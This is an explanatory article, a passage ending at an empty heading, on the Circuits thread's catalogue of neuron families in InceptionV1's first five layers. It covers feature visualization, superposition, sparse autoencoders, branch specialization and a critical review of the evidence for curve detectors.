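# The feature catalogue of InceptionV1's early layers: what the Circuits thread found and what held up

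## What a feature in a vision network is, and how one is studied

InceptionV1 is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Researchers at Google and two American universities built it in 2014, and it won that year's ImageNet challenge, a public contest in which programs label photographs. In 2020 and 2021, a group at the AI company OpenAI studied what the network's individual neurons compute. They went through the early ones one at a time and sorted them into families such as curve detectors and color-contrast units. The online journal Distill published their articles as a series called the Circuits thread. Distill estimated that the whole network had around 10,000 neurons and told readers to treat the articles as early-stage exploratory research.

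The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. A trained network is a long list of numbers that nobody chose by hand, so its builders can measure how often it is right without knowing how it arrives at an answer. If those numbers break down into parts that a person can name, someone could in principle reverse-engineer the whole network. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls the Circuits thread the original project of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that attempts this reverse-engineering.

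### The network

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presents InceptionV1 under its contest name, GoogLeNet. The network has 22 layers with trainable weights, takes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, and was trained on about 1.2 million labeled photographs. The contest entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image, and its top five guesses missed the correct category for 6.67% of images. A single network using one crop per image missed it for 10.07%. The Circuits researchers studied a single network of this design.

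Most of the layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters, each a grid of weights, and slides every filter across its input. At each position it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative total with zero. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In symbols, filter k produces

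a_k(x, y) = max(0, b_k + Σ W_k(i, j, c) · p_c(x + i, y + j))

where b_k is the bias, p_c is the c-th channel of the input, and the sum runs over the positions (i, j) inside the filter and over all the input's channels. For the first layer the channels are red, green and blue. Each filter's grid of outputs then becomes one channel of the input to the next layer. Since a filter has the same weights everywhere, its channel computes the same function at every place in the image. In the Circuits articles a neuron, or unit, is one such channel.

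A unit's receptive field is the patch of the original image that can affect its value at one position. It widens from layer to layer because each filter covers several positions of the layer below. Pooling steps between some layers widen it further by keeping only the largest value in each small neighborhood and halving the grid. The Circuits catalogue covers the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers. The receptive fields in the table are calculated from the filter and step sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list.

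| Layer | Filter sizes | Grid of positions | Neurons | Largest receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 64 | 7×7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 | 11×11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 | 19×19 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 28×28 | 256 | 59×59 |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 28×28 | 480 | 91×91 |

InceptionV1 introduced the "mixed" layers, each of which sends its input down four parallel branches, with 1×1 filters, 3×3 filters, 5×5 filters and a pooling step, and then stacks the outputs. In mixed3b the four branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 neurons. Large filters over many channels need many weights, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches begin with a bottleneck, a set of 1×1 filters that reduces the number of channels. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, the bottleneck reduces 256 channels to 32, which cuts the branch's weights from about 614,000 to about 85,000. It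 also adds an intermediate stage between the neurons in mixed3a and those in mixed3b, which makes the connections between them harder to interpret.

### Three claims and a dispute

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) opened the Circuits thread with three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, and a single neuron is the simplest case. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study as rigorously as the features. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across networks and tasks.

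"Zoom In" calls its three claims "speculative" and models them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong. The support for the claims in "Zoom In" is also uneven. The evidence for universality is that curve detectors and a few other low-level features recur in networks such as AlexNet and VGG19, and the paper calls this evidence anecdotal. The claim about circuits is easier to test, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

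Many researchers doubted even the first claim. Olah and colleagues say that some researchers considered the existence of meaningful neurons almost trivial, while others thought the reported cases were mistakes. The sceptical papers they cite include work by Geirhos and colleagues on the bias of ImageNet networks towards texture, and by Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a classifier fail. On a strong reading of such results, a network that labels dogs correctly may be responding to patches of fur, or to patterns that people cannot see. Other critics held that neurons that look meaningful matter less than those that do not. Part of the trouble was that people had no settled way to state the difference between a real dog detector and a texture detector whose output correlates closely with dogs, which respond to nearly the same photographs.

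If neurons deserve special attention, they should also be easier to interpret than random directions in the same layer. The evidence for this was mixed. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) cite one group that found random directions just as meaningful and another that found neurons interpretable more often. In the three researchers' own experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. This gives some reason to study neurons first, but not to study only neurons.

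The early layers are a sensible place to have this argument because nearly everyone accepts that the first layer of a vision network contains Gabor filters, which are simple edge detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose curves as their test case in *Curve Detectors* because a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge, and because one can trace how a neuron a few layers deep is computed from the pixels.

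### Examining a neuron

Feature visualization produces an image that makes a chosen neuron respond strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the response, adjust the pixels to increase it, and repeat. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares this to how neuroscientists search for a brain cell's preferred stimulus. Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce fine-grained speckle that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Practitioners therefore penalize abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, or they shift, rotate and rescale the image a little at every step so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Some use a second network, trained on photographs, to keep the image realistic, though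 this makes it unclear which network supplied a given detail.

A single optimized image can also mislead by showing only one facet of what a neuron responds to. The remedy in *Feature Visualization* is to optimize several images together, with an added term that favors differences among them. For unit 143 of layer mixed4a, a single image with eyes and downward curves suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. Some images in the varied set had no eyes, which suggested that it responded to fur texture. Photographs broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon with much the same color and texture as dog fur.

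Those photographs are dataset examples, which are real images, or crops of them, chosen by how strongly they activate the neuron. Looking only at the strongest ones can make a neuron seem more selective than it is. Gorton divides the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and samples at random from each. Cammarata and colleagues also look at the values before the ReLU, which show whether an inactive neuron was close to firing or far below the threshold. Dataset examples and feature visualization partly compensate for each other's limitations. Everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the response, whereas a photograph also contains things that merely accompany the cause. But photographs can reveal a second kind of stimulus that the optimization missed.

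Neither method is well suited to measurement, because photographs do not come with labels such as "radius 60 pixels, tilted 30 degrees". Cammarata and colleagues instead wrote a program that draws curves of any orientation and radius, and recorded how far each curve raised a neuron's response above its average, in standard deviations. A plot of the response against one property of the stimulus is called a tuning curve. Visual neuroscience has long used both synthetic stimuli and tuning curves. Researchers can also rotate photographs that activate a neuron. If the neuron belongs to a family of detectors for different orientations, its response should fade as the response of the detector for the next orientation rises.

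All of this treats the neuron as a box with an input and an output. To see how it works, one has to read its weights, and *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains how. The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Choosing one input neuron and one output neuron leaves a small grid of numbers. A positive number means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that offset, and a negative number means that it inhibits it. To interpret the grid, one must know what the two neurons respond to, so the researchers put a feature visualization next to each, much as a programmer reverse-engineering compiled code names its variables. For example, a car detector in layer mixed4c has positive weights for window detectors at the top of the grid and for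 wheel detectors at the bottom.

When a bottleneck lies between two neurons, researchers multiply the weights into and out of it and treat the product, called the expanded weights, as one connection. This ignores the ReLU in the middle, which can hide real effects. For example, some neurons respond to a boundary with fine texture on either side of it. Two sets of detectors excite these neurons. Fine texture on the left excites one set and inhibits the other, so the two effects cancel in the expanded weights and fine texture appears to have no influence. Another limitation is that researchers generally focus on the largest weights, and Voss and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much the many small ones matter.

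Olah and colleagues add two checks that depend on weights. One is to see whether the later neurons that use a supposed curve detector's output plausibly need curves, as circle detectors do. The other is to set the weights of an artificial detector by hand, following the proposed explanation, and compare its behavior with the original's.

### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces separate images of whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to a curve or sheen that all three share. Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for tracing circuits. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them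 stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be told apart from the weight alone.

The mixed4c car detector suggests how neurons come to respond to unrelated things. It detects cars cleanly, by combining windows and wheels. Olah and colleagues expected to find another car detector in the next layer, but instead found the car signal spread over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again. They called this superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading features over shared neurons. This saves neurons and causes little confusion if cars and dogs rarely appear together. One circuit is weak evidence for a general theory, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, later produced superposition on purpose in small networks trained on artificial data,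 where they knew the true features in advance. It appeared when the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, and the network had a ReLU at its output.

A case small enough to check by hand has two neurons and three features, A, B and C, each either absent (0) or present (1). Two neurons leave room for only two perpendicular directions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement according to Elhage and colleagues is an equilateral triangle, for example

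A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

where the two numbers are the values of the two neurons, before any ReLU. The first neuron takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so it has no single meaning. To recover the features, multiply the neurons' values by each direction in turn, add up, and set negative results to zero.

| Features present | Values of the two neurons | Recovered A, B, C |
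|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, it is recovered perfectly, because the ReLU removes the interference it causes in the other two outputs. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the result is the same as when none are. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, since it helps only when features are rarely active together.

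Interference also affects how researchers read weights. A later neuron that takes its input from A along the direction (1, 0) also picks up −0.5 of B and of C, so a researcher would find connections to both that may serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, now regard this as a central issue for describing a network's circuits in general, and not only its behavior on one example.

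### Sparse autoencoders

In the triangle the directions are known. In a real network they are not, and the usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It approximates each list of neuron values x as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a constant, each d_i is a direction from a learned dictionary, and f_i(x) ≥ 0 is the strength of feature i in this input. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths, so that the SAE describes each input accurately with few active terms.

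The penalty chooses between reconstructions that are equally exact. In the triangle, the neuron values (1, 0) equal 1·A, but they also equal 2·A + 1·B + 1·C, because the three directions add up to zero. The strengths sum to 1 in the first reconstruction and 4 in the second, so the penalty selects the first, which is the true one. It would select the wrong one if A, B and C tended to occur together, so the method assumes sparsity.

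SAEs became prominent through work on language models. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Gorton applied SAEs to InceptionV1, using dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in the mixed layers. The training data were neuron values at ten positions in each ImageNet image, favoring positions with large values because most of an image is background that barely activates any neurons. Gorton covered only the 3×3 branch in mixed3a and only the 5×5 branch in mixed3b. An SAE doesn't label the directions it finds, so Gorton had to work out what each one responds to from feature visualizations and dataset examples, as the Circuits researchers had done with neurons.

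## How the first five layers were sorted into families

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published the catalogue in 2020 as *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*. They sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families, which are sets of neurons in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as an edge at a dozen different angles. The article grew out of Chris Olah's project to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. Later articles in the thread studied single families in depth.

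The researchers used feature visualizations, dataset examples and weights to place each neuron in a family. Readers can click on any neuron in the article to see the 50 neurons it is most strongly connected to in the previous layer and the 50 in the next, so they don't have to rely on the examples the researchers picked. Olah and colleagues compare this sorting to Mendeleev's, who is said to have arrived at the periodic table by writing the elements on cards and rearranging them, though they note that some historians doubt he used cards. On this view, a classification can be useful before anyone has a theory that justifies it. Biologists, for example, classified species long before genetics or the theory of evolution explained the groups.

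### From edges to object boundaries

The table lists the main families in each layer and, for some of them, the number of neurons.

| Layer | Neurons | Main families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters (28), color contrast (about 26), unclassified (about 10) |
| conv2d1 | 64 | low frequency, Gabor-like, complex Gabor, color contrast, multicolor, color, hatch, unclassified |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines (about 48), color contrast, color center-surround, textures, tiny curves, corners, diverging lines, tiny circle (1) |
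| mixed3a | 256 | high-low frequency (15), black-and-white versus color (9), curves, small circles and eyes, triangles and other angles, brightness gradients, fur precursors |
| mixed3b | 480 | curve-related shapes (30, including 10 curve detectors), boundaries, fur, eyes, small heads, brightness gradients, color center-surround, unclassified |

Two families dominate conv2d0, as they do the first layer of every vision network the group had examined. Color-contrast neurons respond to one color next to an opposing one. A Gabor filter responds to light and dark stripes at one orientation. In an idealized Gabor filter, the weight at pixel (x, y) is

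w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

where u is the pixel's distance from the filter's center, measured across the stripes. The wavelength λ sets the width of the stripes, σ sets the size of the patch, and the phase φ sets which stripes are light. When the patch is only a stripe or two wide, the filter works as an edge detector. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, count 28 Gabor filters in the layer. The newsletter Dynamically Typed, in its write-up of the catalogue, puts 85% of the layer in the two families together, which leaves about ten neurons outside them.

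InceptionV1's filters are messier than the formula. Olah and colleagues suspect, though they say they have no way of knowing, that the training signal didn't reach the earliest layers very well because the network predates batch normalization and the Adam optimizer, which make deep networks easier to train.

The neurons in conv2d1 respond to much the same patterns as those in conv2d0 but are less sensitive to variation in them. Complex Gabor neurons are the clearest example, and their circuit is simple enough to work through below. The next layer, conv2d2, has 3×3 filters, so its neurons can combine edges from neighboring positions. About a quarter of them are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to a patch of stripes. Others detect tiny curves, corners or diverging lines, and one detects a very small circle. Feature visualizations of the tiny curve detectors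 show curves made of short Gabor segments. All these neurons also respond moderately to partial matches. For example, a line detector responds somewhat to a small curve that runs along the line for a short distance.

Features become much more varied in mixed3a. This layer contains curve detectors, color neurons that compare a color with the absence of color, and the high-low frequency detectors that the later article *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines. Its small-circle and eye detectors combine tiny curves with the circle detector from conv2d2. Its triangle detectors combine lines, but later neurons mostly use them as detectors for several edges at once, or combine them with many other neurons to detect convex boundaries. The name "triangle detector" therefore describes the image that excites the neuron most, but gives little information about how the network uses its output.

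The last layer in the catalogue, mixed3b, contains simple color neurons as well as neurons that detect small heads. Many of its shape detectors respond to arrangements of curves, including circles, spirals, S-shapes, and "evolutes", the group's name for curves that face away from the middle. Oriented fur detectors respond to fur that parts like hair on a head. They combine simpler fur detectors from mixed3a whose directions converge. Olah and colleagues attribute these oriented fur detectors to the many dogs in ImageNet.

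Boundary detectors are the family that changes most from the layers below. Their weights show that they combine several signs that one object ends and another begins, including lines, changes of color, and changes from fine to coarse texture, though someone who saw only their feature visualizations and dataset examples could mistake them for edge or curve detectors. The texture cue, which comes from the high-low frequency detectors, may be the most important. The direction of the change makes little difference. A striped shirt has many edges but few of the other cues, so the combination should separate objects better than edges alone. Olah and colleagues suggest that boundary detection is the "goal" of high-low frequency detectors, meaning that training produced them because boundary detectors could use them.

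The evidence for this account comes from visualizations and weights. A more direct test would compare the neurons' responses with outlines that people had drawn around objects. There is also some evidence that the family isn't uniform. Gorton applied a sparse autoencoder to mixed3b and found that neuron 376, which responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side, appears to combine a general boundary detector with a fur boundary detector in the same orientation.

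### How a complex Gabor neuron works

A Gabor filter responds to an edge only if the edge is in the right place and the correct side is dark, although these details usually don't matter for finding an edge. A complex Gabor neuron responds to edges of one orientation, largely regardless of their position or which side is dark. Neuroscientists have long known of cells in the visual cortex that behave similarly, which they call complex cells.

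The filters in conv2d1 are 1×1, so a neuron there takes a weighted sum of the 64 values that arrive from conv2d0 at one position. Let s be the match between a Gabor filter and the patch of image under it, before the ReLU. If light and dark in the patch change places, the match becomes −s. The filter's output is max(0, s), so it is silent for one of the two versions. But Gabor filters almost always come in reciprocal pairs, in which one filter's weights are the negatives of the other's. The partner outputs max(0, −s), and a neuron that adds the two with equal weights computes

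max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|

which is the same for both versions. The ReLU is essential here. Without it the sum would be s − s = 0 for every image.

The response still depends on the position of the stripes. If they slide a quarter of a wavelength out of alignment with the filter, the match drops to zero, because the light stripes now cover as much positive weight as negative weight. A second reciprocal pair, offset by a quarter of a wavelength, solves this by responding most strongly where the first pair's match is zero. In the ideal case, a shift of t wavelengths gives a match of cos(2πt) with the first pair and sin(2πt) with the second.

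| Shift of the pattern, in wavelengths | First pair | Second pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.71 and 0 | 0.71 and 0 | 1.41 |
| 1/4 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 (light and dark swapped) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| 5/8 | 0 and 0.71 | 0 and 0.71 | 1.41 |

Each of the four filters outputs zero at half of all positions, but their sum stays between 1 and 1.41. Stripes at right angles to the filters activate none of them, so the sum is still selective for orientation.

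InceptionV1 only approximates this scheme. Its filters are irregular, and a complex Gabor neuron combines several filters with similar orientations, weighting them unequally. Pooling between the two layers also makes exact position matter less. Olah and colleagues call this general pattern a "union over cases", in which a neuron detects several versions of something by adding up the outputs of the detectors for each version. A boundary detector that responds to fine texture on either side follows the same pattern.

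### What the labels are worth

Olah and colleagues describe the families as "ad-hoc, human defined collections of features" meant mainly to help researchers find their way around. They suspect that some families are "real", but many others are categories of convenience or ones in which they have little confidence. Their study of individual neurons ranged from a few minutes' work to enough to fill an article.

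Researchers did not understand every neuron they sorted into a family. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. That would leave about 210 of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers unaccounted for, though the slides don't define "quite well". The hardest cases were in mixed3b, where some neurons seem to be partway to detecting certain animal body parts but also respond to many other things, and no short description fits them.

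Some neurons may have been hard to classify because they combine features from several families. Olah and colleagues could not categorize neuron 44 of conv2d1. Gorton's sparse autoencoder split it into brightness gradients of various orientations, color contrast, and complex Gabor filters, each of which has its own family in the catalogue. In such cases the families may be adequate, but a neuron can belong to more than one.

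Instead of sorting neurons by hand, researchers can have a program label them. Network Dissection, introduced by Bau, Zhou and colleagues in 2017, uses photographs in which people have marked the objects, textures and colors. The program finds the regions where a neuron responds most strongly and compares them with the regions that carry each label. Each label's score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover (intersection over union, or IoU). The neuron gets the best-scoring label if the score passes a threshold, commonly 0.04. This threshold is low, since if the neuron's region and the labeled region each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of eight pixels is enough.

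Olah and colleagues compared their categories with these automatic labels in mixed3b. Many neurons that looked to them like curve, boundary or eye detectors were weakly matched to something else, often a kind of object that such an early layer could hardly detect. The best label for neuron 372 was "cat", but the neuron appears to detect whiskers that point to the left. The program can choose only among the labels in its image set, so if nobody marked the whiskers, it chooses "cat" instead. This can happen even earlier in a network. A results page from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where the method originated, shows that only 13 of the 96 neurons in a different network's first layer reach the threshold. One of the 13 is labelled "sky", though a first-layer neuron responds to only a small patch of pixels. Sorting by hand avoids such errors because a person can invent the category "whiskers", but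 other people can't easily check the result because there is no score or threshold.

### Families and branches

Olah and colleagues ended by asking whether their families are fundamental clusters or a taxonomy that is convenient for people but otherwise somewhat arbitrary. InceptionV1's design allows a partial test, because each mixed layer has four branches and nobody assigned features to them. If the families were arbitrary, their members should be scattered across the branches roughly in proportion to the branches' sizes.

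*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that some families are concentrated in one branch of a layer. All nine neurons in mixed3a that distinguish black-and-white from color are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480. That branch also has more than its share of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which use some of the same components as curves.

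Voss and colleagues put the probability of the mixed3a result arising by chance below 1 in 10⁸. The branch holds one eighth of the layer, so if each of the nine neurons had landed in a branch at random, the probability of all nine landing in this one would be (1/8)⁹, or about 1 in 134 million. Because two neurons can't take the same place, the probability is lower still, about 1 in 400 million. For the curves, (1/5)³⁰ is about 1 in 10²¹, and the article gives an upper limit of 1 in 10²⁰. The researchers presumably noticed the most striking families first, which makes the true odds less extreme, but no plausible number of families and branches would make chance a likely explanation.

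Chance is ruled out, but three weaknesses remain. First, the neurons in the 5×5 branch share a bottleneck, and the researchers used incoming weights as evidence when they sorted the neurons, so the families are not completely independent of the branches. Second, the group of 30 is very broad. It includes curves, double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes, so the result supports grouping these together but not the finer divisions between them. Third, as Voss and colleagues point out, the 5×5 branch has larger filters than its neighbors, so curves might collect there simply because a curve takes up more room than an edge. They reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent layers with fairly similar features at the same scale, yet the 5×5 branch specializes in color in one and curves in the other.

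AlexNet, which won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, doesn't have this problem. Its designers split the early layers into two branches to fit them on two graphics processors, and both branches had filters of the same size. Black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch and low-frequency color detectors in the other. According to Voss and colleagues, the same division appears when AlexNet is retrained, when the first layers of other networks are split in two, and when the training photographs show places instead of objects. They suspect a feedback loop. If the first half of a branch happens to have slightly more color features, the second half will form features that use color, which in turn leads the first half to form more of them.

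The same division may also exist without branches, which may only make it visible. To check this, Voss and colleagues took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of a reimplemented InceptionV1, where there are no branches, and ignored their signs. Singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, then showed which neurons tend to connect to the same neurons in the next layer. The strongest pattern separated color from black-and-white, and the next appeared to separate high from low frequencies. They therefore expected that a network with more than two branches would also divide its features by frequency. When they trained a small network with four, the branches specialized in high-frequency black-and-white patterns, mid-frequency patterns mostly without color, mid-frequency color, and low-frequency color. This is better evidence than the counts,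 because the division came from the weights before anyone sorted the neurons, but it covers only the coarsest distinctions and the first layers.

Dey and colleagues looked for the catalogue's distinctions in the activations of conv2d0 and conv2d1, which they recorded at one random position in each of a million images. They analyzed these activations with independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding directions along which data vary independently of one another. In an earlier test on 28 artificial Gabor filters, ICA had correctly recovered frequency, angle and phase, while three other methods each missed at least one. Based on the catalogue, they expected to find the same three properties in InceptionV1, along with four color contrasts such as green against purple. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers.

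This agreement is not fully independent, because Dey and colleagues judged by eye what changed along each component, and they warn that people are more likely to notice a change they already expect. They made no predictions for conv2d1's other families, such as hatch textures, so the test does not cover those. They also left the later layers for future work, partly because they had no clear expectations to compare the results with.

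Gorton first trained on single branches, assuming that a feature would stay in the branch whose filter size suited it best. Training on the whole of mixed3b showed that many features were spread over several branches. Curve features were again among the most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. All 30 curve neurons were in that branch, but features specialize to varying degrees because neurons in different branches help represent the same feature.

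The hand-made catalogue stops at mixed3b, so later layers have no families to count. Voss and colleagues thought that the 5×5 branch of mixed4a specialized in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but they had no full taxonomy to test this with. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the search for branch specialization to mixed4a through mixed4e. It used k-sparse autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features for each input (here 32) and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. Bozoukov gave each autoencoder 16 times as many features as its layer has neurons and trained it on about a billion activations from the whole layer.

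The mixed4a features fit the earlier guess about complex shapes. In the next four layers, the features concentrated in the 5×5 branch mostly concern animals. In mixed4b and mixed4c, many respond to animals facing a particular way or in a particular part of the image, and in mixed4d and mixed4e they tend to be specific to a species. Color features in mixed4d rely mainly on the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a path through the 5×5 branches, from animals facing left or right in mixed4b, to animal faces in mixed4c, to white dog fur and dog legs in mixed4d.

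These are selected examples, and Bozoukov doesn't claim a full taxonomy. The numbers are also weaker evidence than they first appear. In mixed4d, the 5×5 branch accounts for 0.4 to 0.6 of the typical animal-part feature, measured by the size of its weights. The branch has 64 of the layer's 528 neurons, or 12%. If the measure is a plain sum of weights, a feature spread evenly over the layer would score 0.12, so 0.4 is a clear sign of specialization. But if it is the usual Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, an evenly spread feature would already score 0.35.

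## Curve detectors: the original evidence

Ten neurons in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues put the neurons' preferred radius at around 60 pixels, in a network that takes images 224 pixels wide. This family has been studied more closely than any other in the catalogue. The Circuits researchers first expected to understand it in a week, but they spent months on it and published one article about what the neurons respond to and another about how their weights work.

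Nobody designed InceptionV1's curve detectors. The network was trained only to name the right category for an image, and curves are not among the categories. Finding curves in ordinary photographs is also hard for conventional computer vision, and the researchers describe the problem as arguably unsolved. A sceptic could therefore suspect that the neurons respond to something simpler that often accompanies a curve. Curve detectors are also easy to confuse with other neurons. Olah and colleagues exclude neurons that use curves to detect a larger shape, such as a circle or a spiral, and neurons that respond to straight lines or sharp corners.

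### Four claims and seven arguments

When one of the ten neurons fires strongly, there is reliably a curve in the image. That much is easy to show. The researchers also made four claims that they expected people to contest:

- Causality: the curve itself makes the neuron fire, and not some other pattern that tends to occur with curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to many kinds of curve. It tolerates a wide range of radii and largely ignores brightness, color and texture.
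- Purity: the neuron has no meaningful second function. If it responds weakly to an edge or an angle, that is a by-product of the way it detects curves.
- Family: the neurons together cover all orientations.

Olah and colleagues listed seven arguments for curve detectors in "Zoom In" before the group published the details. The last three depend on the network's weights.

| Argument | What the researchers report | What it supports |
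|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images show curves, even with an added term that rewards variety | Causality, and to some extent purity |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that excite a neuron strongly contain curves at its orientation, and moderate responses go with flawed or tilted curves | Purity |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite a neuron near its orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly | Generality |
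| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one detector's response fades and the next one's rises | Family |
| Feature implementation | The weights amount to a recognizable method of detecting curves, with no sign of a second cause of firing | Causality and purity |
| Feature use | Later neurons that use the output detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces | The view that the rest of the network uses the signal as a curve signal |
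| Handwritten circuits | Weights that a person sets by hand produce similar detectors | The explanation as a whole |

Olah and colleagues conclude from these seven arguments that curves make the neurons fire, that each neuron prefers its own orientation, and that any other stimulus that excites them must be rare or have a weak effect. They also point out that none of the arguments is specific to curves, so other researchers could use the same list to test a proposed dog detector.

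### What unit 379 responds to

Some experiments needed a lot of manual work, so the researchers did them on only one of the ten neurons, unit 379. They expected the main ideas to apply to the other nine, which is reasonable if the ten are rotated versions of one another, but they did not repeat the manual work to check.

Unit 379 fires in only about 11% of cases, and its average value before the ReLU is about −200. When it fires, its activations follow an exponential distribution, so they become rarer by the same factor with each equal increase in value.

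The researchers sampled images from the unit's whole range of activations, including negative ones. The highest activations came from curves that resemble the unit's feature visualization. Weak positive activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly misaligned or flawed in some other way. Activations near zero mostly came from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off the preferred orientation. The most negative activations came from curves even further off. This last result helps support the causality claim, because a neuron that responded to something that generally accompanies curves, such as smooth outlines, would have no obvious reason to be most strongly inhibited by curves at the wrong angle.

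Photographs can still mislead, because each one yields a single number that doesn't show which part of the image was responsible. Many of the images that excite unit 379 most are of clocks, so someone could mistake it for a clock detector. To find the cause, the researchers used attribution, which divides a neuron's value among its inputs. Before the ReLU, the value is

z = b + Σ w_i · a_i

where b is the bias, a_i is the activation of an earlier neuron at some position, and w_i is the weight that connects it. The attribution to each input is the product w_i · a_i. Suppose, for example, that the bias is −50 and three earlier neurons are active. An early curve detector with activation 300 and weight 0.5 contributes 150, a line detector with activation 100 and weight 0.2 contributes 20, and a detector for the opposite curve with activation 40 and weight −0.5 contributes −20. The total is 100,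 and most of it is due to the early curve detector.

Long lists of such products are hard to read, so the researchers turned each list into an image. They optimized the image to excite the earlier neurons in proportion to the size of their contributions, ignoring the signs so that it would also show whatever had inhibited the unit. The images showed curves, which supports the claim that the unit responds to the rounded shapes in these photographs and not to clocks as such. The calculated contributions are only approximate, though, because they leave out the ReLU in the bottleneck between mixed3a and the unit.

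Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, then sorted more than 800 images by eye without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each activation interval of 100, so that the rare strong activations were well represented. He counted an image as a curve if it contained a curve at roughly the unit's orientation that crossed most of the image's width, and as imperfect if the curve had a significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc. He classed curves more than 45 degrees off as "opposing" and images without a curve as "unrelated".

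The labels agreed well with the activations, and strong activations almost always went with curves. But many images that activated the unit were labelled "unrelated". Attribution pictures for many of these showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. After hundreds of images he had started to see afterimages, and he could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. The researchers suggested that in such cases unit 379 detects curves better than a human does.

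That may be true, but attribution can't establish it, because the picture is made from the previous layer's features, which include early curve detectors. If one of those fires by mistake, the picture will show a curve that isn't in the photograph. Having several people label the same images, preferably people with no stake in the result, would have been more convincing. Their disagreements would have shown how many of the "unrelated" labels were mistakes. Cammarata labelled the images without seeing the activations, which protects against the most obvious bias, but he knew what the unit was supposed to detect.

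### Rare activations and expected value

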